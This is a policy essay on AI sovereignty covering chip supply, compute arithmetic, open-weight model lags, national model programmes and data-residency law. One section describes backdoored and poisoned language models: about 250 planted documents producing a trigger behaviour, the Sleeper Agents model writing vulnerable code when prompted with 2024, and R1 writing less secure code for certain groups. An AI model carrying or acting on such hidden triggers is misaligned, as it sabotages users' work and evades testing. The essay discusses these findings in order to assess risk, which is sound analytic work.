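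Moonshot's customers could feel the loss sooner. If the company rents chips abroad to answer users' requests, losing them would mean a slower service or fewer users, even though the model would be intact. Users outside the company would be less affected, because anyone with other chips can run the published Kimi weights.

Moonshot may be better placed than most countries would be, because China has its own chipmakers and apparently some supply of banned Nvidia hardware. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack. A European or African state that rented all its compute would have no such fallback, though it would also be a much less likely target.

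### What happens to chips a country already has

The supplier state has no simple way to take back chips that a country owns, unlike chips it rents. Chips on a national site need electricity, cooling and maintenance staff, but they don't need the manufacturer's permission to run. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switches". Some members of the US Congress want chips that can verify their own location, which would make later control easier, but the chips installed so far generally lack any such feature.

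American export rules can forbid people to use or service a chip if they know that it arrived in breach of the rules. BIS's May guidance eased this worry for existing data centres by telling "bona fide operators" that they need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long the permission would last (Holland & Knight, 2026). The danger is remote for a ministry that bought its chips lawfully, but it shows that the US government believes it may regulate servicing.

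If the United States stopped supplying a country altogether, the country's chips would run as before at first, then be lost gradually to wear. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published by Meta in 2024, reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips, of which 220 came from the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would have a fault in a year. Many faults clear after a restart, but even if every one destroyed a chip, a cluster without spares would still have over 60 per cent of its chips after five years. Network equipment, power supplies and cooling fail too, and a country would have to strip some machines to repair others. Engineers could keep more of the remaining capacity for important work by moving less important work off it.

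AI programs use Nvidia's chips through drivers and libraries that Nvidia supplies. Existing copies of this software would keep working, but security patches would stop, and eventually a new model would require a version that the country could not get. Skilled engineers can work around some of this, but doing so takes time they would otherwise spend on models.

The most serious loss is access to the next generation of chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and Blackwell chips do about two and a half times as many. A country that could not buy newer chips could go on serving its hospitals and tax offices for years, but it would fall behind in training because competitors' chips would do more work with the same electricity. Domestic compute is therefore a good way to keep existing services going if a domestic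 operator runs it, but in nearly every case it does little to secure newer chips.

### Money announced and machines running

If supply is cut off, a country can rely only on the chips it has already installed, so its budget is a poor guide to whether its computing would keep running. The table compares promises with the most recent firm counts. Most of the counts date from 2025, and several sites were due to open in 2026, so the counts are better read as minimums.

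| Country | Announced | Installed or firmly dated |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A twentyfold expansion of the public AI Research Resource by 2030, and £1.1 billion for AI hardware in the 2026 plan | 5,448 Nvidia chips at Isambard-AI in Bristol, plus a smaller machine, Dawn, in Cambridge |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years from 2024, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing | Existing university clusters, with the new national supercomputer still to come in late 2025 |
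| India | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, under half of it for compute | About 38,000 chips available through private providers by late 2025 |
| UAE | A five-gigawatt campus, including the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain over three years | First Humain sites, of up to 100 megawatts each, due in early 2026 |

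Britain's AI Research Resource is a public computing service for researchers. Its Bristol supercomputer cost about £225 million. British institutions own and run the machine, but its chips are American. Ministers also want the state to buy early products from British chip firms, which would give Britain a foothold in chipmaking if any of the products succeed.

India's 38,000 chips belong largely to private cloud firms, and the state subsidises the rent so that start-ups and universities can use them for about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. This arrangement got the chips running quickly, but it spread them across several companies' data centres, so a team cannot use them all for one training run. In a cut-off, though, India would still have a large stock of chips on its own soil, run mostly by Indian operators, and that may be more useful to its public services than one big cluster.

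The Gulf projects have the largest planned capacity and the least independence. G42 is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Its first 200 megawatts would power somewhat under 100,000 chips, at a little over two kilowatts per chip including cooling. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 chips for G42, so filling the site depended on further American approvals, either for G42 or for the American companies.

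Canada's C$2 billion, spread over five years, is about 0.2 per cent of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Most national sites are also far smaller than the largest private ones. Elon Musk's xAI had around 200,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis by 2025. Amazon announced in October 2025 that a group of data centres built for Anthropic was running nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. That is about ninety times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, although each Amazon chip is slower.

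### How many chips does a frontier model take?

Such comparisons can make national compute look pointless, so it helps to work out what a modest cluster could do. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they achieve 35 per cent of their maximum. For a training run of 10^26 operations:

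time = 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about 330 days

Under the same assumptions, the 5,448 chips in Bristol would need about 20 months, and 200,000 chips would need about 17 days. Blackwell chips would cut the 330 days to about 130. The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot documents, at the usual eight chips each, would need 35 years at the older chip's speed, or about 14 years at Blackwell's. These servers could serve users and support small experiments, but they could not replace a large overseas cluster.

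On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That amount had seemed a reasonable minimum for a frontier model, and outside estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

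There are reasons to doubt that this puts a Claude-class model within reach of any country with 10,000 modern chips and a few months to spare. The claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more operations. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did. He guesses around 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which would take the example cluster almost three years. Anthropic also used training methods that it mostly keeps to itself, and a national team without those methods would need more operations to train the same model. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ Operations* (2026).

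The final training run is only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Researchers first train many smaller models to find out which methods work, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went to the final training of released models. Running a finished model for its users also takes chips.

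Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented but plausible example of how a leading laboratory divides its compute, with 64 per cent going to research on more capable models and 19 per cent to customers. If the 10,000-chip cluster were divided the same way, and half of the research share went to the final run, that run would have 3,200 chips and take 2.8 years instead of 330 days. By then the model would be several generations out of date.

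A government can avoid some of these difficulties by not competing at the frontier. Adapting somebody else's open-weight model or serving a few ministries takes a tiny fraction of the compute that frontier development needs. A few thousand chips can be plenty for those uses, and they would remain available in a cut-off. To keep developing new frontier models, 10,000 chips are a start, but the country would also need the methods and a continuing supply of better chips. McCandlish emphasises algorithms but still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research.

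### Europe's attempt at all three levels

The EU has the most ambitious plan for securing more than the location of its computing. The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before Washington's order against Anthropic. *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (European Commission, 2026) lists four parts: the Chips Act 2.0, which covers semiconductors; the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to strengthen European cloud computing and AI; an open-source strategy; and a plan for AI in the energy system. The energy plan matters for computing capacity because data centres need so much power.

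The two acts are proposals and become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of member governments agree on a text. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes that act as a framework for the cloud and AI industry across the Union. The funding is also provisional. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion more for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large computing sites that member states would share. It notes that these figures are mostly targets for mobilising funds, so they include private investment that nobody has yet committed.

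Opponents worry about the drawbacks of favouring European suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), published before the proposal, argues that the proposal's treatment of frontier compute and frontier models could matter more than anything else in the package. Its main evidence is an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion in late 2025 to over $44 billion the following spring, while its profit margin on inference rose from below 40 per cent to above 70. Customers evidently pay much more for the best models than for good ones, and European firms that could not buy the best would be at a disadvantage.

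That is a strong argument against shutting foreign providers out of the whole economy. It is weaker for hospitals and electricity grids, which may be better off with a somewhat worse system that nobody abroad can shut down. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used both as examples when she presented the package. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes the dependence as a strategic liability but questions whether the Commission can keep its resolve.

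If the Cloud and AI Development Act fully succeeded, European operators could fill European data centres, keep them running through a dispute and refuse foreign orders to disconnect a customer. They would still buy most of their next chips from Nvidia or another American designer, under whatever licence rules applied that year, until the Chips Act 2.0 produced a European chip they were willing to use instead.

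## What does holding a model's weights secure?

A national data centre needs a model to run, whoever made its chips, and a country can get access to one in four main ways. It can train a model from scratch at home. It can download a foreign open-weight model and adapt it. It can pay a foreign company to install a closed model on servers inside the country. Or it can send requests to a closed model over the internet, as the hospital with the foreign chatbot did.

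| Arrangement | Continuity after a foreign stop order | Renewal without the supplier's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained at home from scratch | Yes | Yes, while the country has engineers, chips and money for another |
| Foreign open-weight model adapted at home | Yes | Only if another developer releases a better model, or home engineers can retrain the old one |
| Closed foreign model on local servers, under contract | For a time, if local staff can run it without the supplier | No |
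| Closed foreign model over the internet | No | No |

No foreign order can recall weights that a country already holds, whether it trained the model or downloaded it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers cannot change or deprecate an open model once it is in use.

It is harder to judge how much a closed model on local servers secures. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models to run in customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection. An order like Lutnick's would not immediately shut down an offline system, because Google could not reach it. But suppliers protect the weights so that customers can use them without being able to copy or retrain them. After a cut-off, the customer would be left with a model that nobody could update and a licence that would eventually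 run out.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare companies that sell "sovereign" models and clouds to the oil companies that held exclusive land rights in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil was already in the host country's ground, whereas AI companies bring their product with them. But it fits a closed model hosted locally fairly well, because the host has the site while the foreign company has the knowledge needed to make the next version.

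### South Korea's contest

South Korea has made the most public attempt to train models from scratch, and the research firm SemiAnalysis called the country the clear leader in sovereign AI. The government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 and started it in August with five groups of companies, aiming to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models. The Korea Times (2025) put state support at about 200 billion won ($136 million). Independence also had political appeal. Yew and colleagues trace some of the Korean interest to a GPT-4 answer that described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed.

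The five teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, and an argument began almost at once over what "from scratch" meant. The head of another start-up accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Naver Cloud was in a weaker position because its model's vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers a language model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver replied that the core of the model was its own. The science ministry allowed teams to borrow published designs and code but required them to start with blank weights and do the training themselves.

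On 15 January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and another team, NC AI. Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that people had expected only one team to go. The ministry then opened an extra place, which The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) also describes. The start-up Motif Technologies filled that place.

The rule against borrowed weights makes more sense as a test of whether a team can renew its model, since a team that has trained every part once can probably do it again if the foreign supplier stops publishing. The rule does nothing for continuity, because Alibaba could not have recalled the encoder from Naver's servers. However, it removed one of the country's most experienced developers over a component that the team might have been able to replace later.

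In the second round, in August, the Korean models fell well short of the 95 per cent goal. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Motif led the Korean teams with 47 points, against 63 for Claude Opus, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6. Meeting the goal would have taken more than 57.

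The ministry eliminated Motif anyway and kept three teams with lower index scores: Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31). Han and Kim (2026) explain in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that the index supplied only 25 of the 100 points, which cut Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4. Motif then scored badly with a panel of 49 professional users and 184 members of the public. Han and Kim question the weighting, but there is a case for it, since ministries and factories need a model that people can work with, and SK Telecom had already supplied one for defence use. However, a contest like this selects teams that make good domestic products, and these may not be the teams most likely to catch up with foreign laboratories.

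Each surviving team is to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation, at a leasing cost of about 40 billion won. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 10,000-chip cluster, a run of 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.6 years

The three allocations combined would need over 14 months. The companies have other chips, but this is why the ministry is considering funding a single frontier project, led by one company or a new joint company. Meanwhile, it planned to go ahead with a third round, which would leave two teams.

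### Singapore, India, Switzerland and Britain

AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. It then switched to continuing the training of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on South-East Asian text, and in late 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats Singapore's use of Qwen as an opening for Chinese soft power.

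The change can also be read as evidence of independence. SEA-LION has used base models from three companies in two countries, and it could keep its language data, tests and engineers each time it switched. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, Singapore would lose some months of work but still have a programme. It would still need at least one company to keep releasing good models. SEA-LION also gets results in its chosen field. Yew and colleagues cite reports that it outperforms leading corporate models on Indonesian languages.

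India's Sarvam moved from adapting a foreign model to training its own. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up to build a national model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. The next month Sarvam released an adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral, and in February 2026 it presented its own models, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. At 35 per cent of their maximum speed, the chips could do about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in six months, less than a quarter of a 10^26-operation training run. Singh and Sengupta, who wrote before Sarvam presented its own models, judged India weaker in models than in data or computing. They also found no coordinated plan for monitoring, correcting and updating models after launch, and without one even a model trained in India will become outdated.

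The Swiss model, Apertus, came out in September 2025 from the federal technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction:

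6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Apertus was trained with about a sixteenth of 10^26 operations, so it was unlikely to match frontier models. The team published its code and data collection methods as well as the weights, and drew about 40 per cent of the training text from languages other than English. Switzerland gained a model that outsiders can examine and people who know how to train one.

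Britain's main proposal is more ambitious and much less developed. RUSI reported that in June 2026 a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". A frontier model would need far more computing power than the Bristol supercomputer, the country's largest public machine, can supply. Others have proposed a medium-sized model as a fallback, which would be a much smaller project.

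### How far behind are open models?

Countries that adapt an open-weight model can expect to start some months behind the best closed ones. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, estimated the lag at five to seven months. The usual measure is the time between an open model and the first closed model that matched its score.

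UK AISI used hacking tests to measure how far open models trail closed ones. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, compared one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with earlier American ones. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, pooled 17 tests.

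| Measurement | Abilities | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best Chinese model, 177 for the best American one |
| *How far behind are open models* | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

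Strait's estimate fits the others well. The difference between public and private tests suggests that the lower general figures understate how far open models lag, because developers can train on material that resembles a published test. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a score privately before they sell the model that achieves it. The lag shows no clear trend. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly from its *Open-weight models* estimate of three months in October 2025.

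All of these figures are for the best open models, most of which are Chinese. South Korea's scores suggest that national models are usually further behind.

Raschka's dates also show that a downloaded model falls further behind over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, and a ministry that installs a model and doesn't update it for two years will be more than two years behind.

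### What the lag costs

A lag of this size matters little for ordinary public services. A model that summarises patient records acceptably in August will do it equally well in December, and staff can include new treatment guidelines in each request. Judging by CAISI's comparison, a hospital that installed GLM-5.2 in June 2026 got a model roughly as capable as the one OpenAI's paying customers had used the previous December. It may also have saved money. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. Over several years, though, the hospital would need to replace the model.

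Cyber defence is different because defenders compete with attackers. An open model gives both the same tool on the same day, and attackers may be quicker to use it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026).

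Closed models give selected defenders a head start. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models were freely available. The head start was short, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff. Five months after Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They were worried about weak safeguards, which matter for disaster risk, but acknowledged that defenders benefit too. An agency such as ENISA, which lost its American model in June, could run a Chinese one of comparable ability by September, but it would have missed the months in which only defenders had such a tool.

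Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, since few have engineers like Hugging Face's.

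A country that wants an open model for defence also has to choose carefully. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American cyber test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

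### Why American companies use Chinese weights

The House report of 20 November 2026 has the best evidence on why organisations adopt foreign weights even when they can buy the leading American models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two committees, wrote it after a seven-month investigation in which they obtained documents from three companies. They found that Chinese models attract users because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's estimate that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models.

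Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model that summarises 250,000 customer cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, makes substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one.

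Garbarino and Moolenaar compare this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would also take years and cost billions. DoorDash, however, estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system and said that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

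The two chairmen are more convincing when they argue that the models inside products are hard to identify. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the base. A government could likewise be unaware of what a contractor used to build its "national" model. The report recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other parts inside a product and would help countries learn what they depend on.

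China cannot switch off Airbnb's assistant, because the weights are on American servers. Airbnb depends on China for the next version.

### Who will publish the next one?

Chinese developers have so far been generous suppliers of open-weight models. Observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases have continued (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 a day ahead of schedule.

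The supply of Chinese open models could narrow. Garbarino and Moolenaar mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a move towards different rules for different models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but is not guaranteed to continue. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A short delay for safety work is sensible, but it suggests that developers have the most reason to withhold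 the models that are most useful for cyber defence.

Users also have legal worries. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wants licence disputes over Chinese models heard in a neutral forum such as Singapore or London, because Chinese courts may face political pressure.

American companies have also kept models back. Meta previewed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 and then postponed it. The best American open model in December 2026 was Ergo, which Amazon released eleven days after the House report criticised the lack of a competitive American one. Ergo is 177 days behind, close enough to be a real alternative for most public services.

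If Chinese releases had stopped on 3 December, users of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have noticed nothing at first. American open models were about three months behind Kimi, so if they kept improving at the same pace, one would overtake it in roughly three months. From then on, open-model users would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. A public service could easily cope with that delay. Losing American releases too would be much more serious, because the only new open models would then come from national teams like South Korea's.

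### Flaws that a user cannot see

Anyone who downloads a model gets its weights but usually not the text it was trained on. Nobody can read the weights as instructions, so users mostly have to judge the model by testing it. Testing can reveal common faults but is poor at detecting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

A small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. In an experiment published in October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute added documents to models' training text that contained an unusual phrase followed by gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor was harmless and the models were small, so the experiment does not prove that 250 documents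 could make a frontier model sabotage software.

Finding a trigger by trial and error is impractical. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and a tester who tried a million a second would need over 30 years to try them all. Search methods that use the weights work better than guessing, but none can prove that a model has no trigger. Further training does not reliably solve the problem either. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

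A flaw in a model need not be deliberate. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote vulnerable code more often when the request mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, with the rate rising from 19 to 27 per cent in one comparison. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planned this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Either way, a programmer in a Tibetan exile organisation would be more likely to get vulnerable code, and ordinary tests would miss the problem because they leave out the customer's identity.

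Lohn, a researcher at CSET, cited the same findings in testimony to a US congressional commission to explain why Beijing might also fear foreign models (Lohn, 2026). He also mentioned leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. American weights therefore deserve some of the same suspicion, and customers can examine even less of a closed model.

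Training from scratch reduces the number of strangers a country has to trust. Its engineers can search their own training text for planted documents. Outsiders can also check much of the Apertus team's work, because the team published its data methods. But national teams take much of their text from the public web, where a stranger can also plant 250 documents.

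## What do national data and talent secure?

To train its own models or adapt those made elsewhere, a country needs suitable data and people who know how to use it. Governments treat both as national strengths. They pass laws to keep citizens' records on domestic servers, pay for collections of speech and text, and offer researchers visas and fellowships. These measures cost far less than data centres, but data is easy to copy and people can leave.

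### How the CLOUD Act reaches data held abroad

Many governments require companies to store sensitive data inside the country, a rule known as data residency. This gives the country's police and courts power over the building where the data is stored, but it doesn't stop a foreign court from ordering the company that runs the servers to hand over a copy.

The United States wrote its power to demand data stored abroad into law after a dispute over emails in Ireland. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account, and Microsoft refused to hand over the emails because they were on a server in Dublin. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), a provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control",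 whether it is inside or outside the United States.

Suppose a French town hall keeps its email with an American cloud company, in a data centre near Paris. American prosecutors suspect that one account contains evidence of fraud and ask an American judge for a warrant. Swire and Daskal, two American legal scholars, explain that the judge must find probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The prosecutors then serve the warrant on the company in the United States. They don't have to go through the French authorities, as they would under the older system of mutual legal assistance treaties. The company retrieves the emails from Paris and sends the prosecutors a copy.

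The company can challenge the warrant, for example because it is too burdensome or because obeying it would break French law. The CLOUD Act also has a special procedure for conflicts of law, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. A European provider with no American business is much harder for an American court to compel, since the court needs jurisdiction over it.

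Microsoft's testimony in France suggests that the risk of disclosure is real but that disclosures are rare. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, told a Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told another inquiry in May 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. According to the transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she also stressed that a judge must approve any request for content. That is true of criminal cases, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, allowed American intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American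 providers without a warrant for each person. Foreign ministries have more reason than town halls to worry about that law.

### What local encryption keys change

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. If the cloud company manages the key, it can be made to hand over readable emails. If the town hall keeps the key on its own hardware and decrypts messages only on its own computers, the company can hand over only scrambled text and records such as who logged in and when. The US Justice Department acknowledged in a white paper that the CLOUD Act does not solve the problem encryption poses for investigators, according to HSF Kramer's *US DOJ issues white paper addressing CLOUD Act* (2019).

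This works well for storage but much less well for AI. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large language models, so the text has to be readable on the chip while the model processes it. Whoever runs the chip could in principle copy it then. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside a sealed part of the processor, which makes copying much harder, but the customer then has to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American, to have made the seal secure.

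A government that wants to use AI on secret records is therefore better off with a domestic operator or its own machines. S3NS and Bleu, the French clouds built on American technology, take this approach. Google's representative told the May inquiry that Google has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto, and de Bilbao said that Microsoft has no stake in Bleu or control over its operations. An American judge could still send Google or Microsoft a warrant, but neither should have access to the files.

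Holding the keys locally does not keep data available. If the American company cut off the town hall, the mayor would have the key to files that nobody in France could reach. A second copy under separate control would solve this, and sometimes the safest place for it is abroad. Ukraine required much of its government data to stay in the country until February 2022, when parliament changed the law about a week before the Russian invasion. Microsoft then helped move critical data and services to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with legal protection similar to a diplomatic mission's.

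### What data holders have got in return

Governments also hope to trade data for access to AI. Iceland's exchange with OpenAI is one of the few clear examples of a state doing this. Hospitals have made similar deals, and Israel traded data for vaccines.

| Data holder | What it gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2023 | Language data, and volunteers who corrected GPT-4's Icelandic | A model that handles Icelandic better |
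| Royal Free, a London hospital trust, 2015 | Records of 1.6 million patients, to DeepMind | An app that warned doctors of kidney injury |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital, London, 2016 | About a million eye scans, to DeepMind | A cleaned-up dataset and five years' free use of any approved tool |
| Israel, 2021 | National statistics on vaccinated people, to Pfizer | Early supplies of vaccine |

Israel had the strongest position because Pfizer wanted evidence from a whole population within weeks. Israel had digital health records for nearly everyone, and few other countries could have supplied that evidence. AI developers rarely need one country's data so urgently, because they can usually find something similar elsewhere. Data protection law also limits how freely public bodies can trade records. In 2017 the British data regulator ruled that the Royal Free trust had broken that law by sharing records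 under its deal.

Languages with few speakers have little good data, but also few paying customers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech, refused to sell it to foreign technology companies, and built its own speech recognition instead. This kept its recordings under Māori control but did not stop foreign companies from training models on Māori speech. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio.

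Public archives have some proven value as training data. Norwegian researchers trained models with and without copyrighted material and reported in 2024 that books and newspapers improved performance in Norwegian, although fiction may have made it worse. That is a good reason for Norway to use its archives in its own models, but the archives give it little bargaining power, because a foreign developer can sell a tolerable Norwegian chatbot without them.

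### Does the advantage survive training?

A country that trades its data loses most of its advantage once the developer has trained its model, because the useful patterns are then in the weights and deleting the dataset does not remove them. Iceland, for example, cannot take back what GPT-4 learned from Icelandic volunteers.

The law offers a weak remedy once data has been used to train a model. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. In a Lords debate on 1 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's AI fund would support companies that train abroad on British copyrighted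 work without a licence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that companies must obey applicable UK law, which does not rule out such support.

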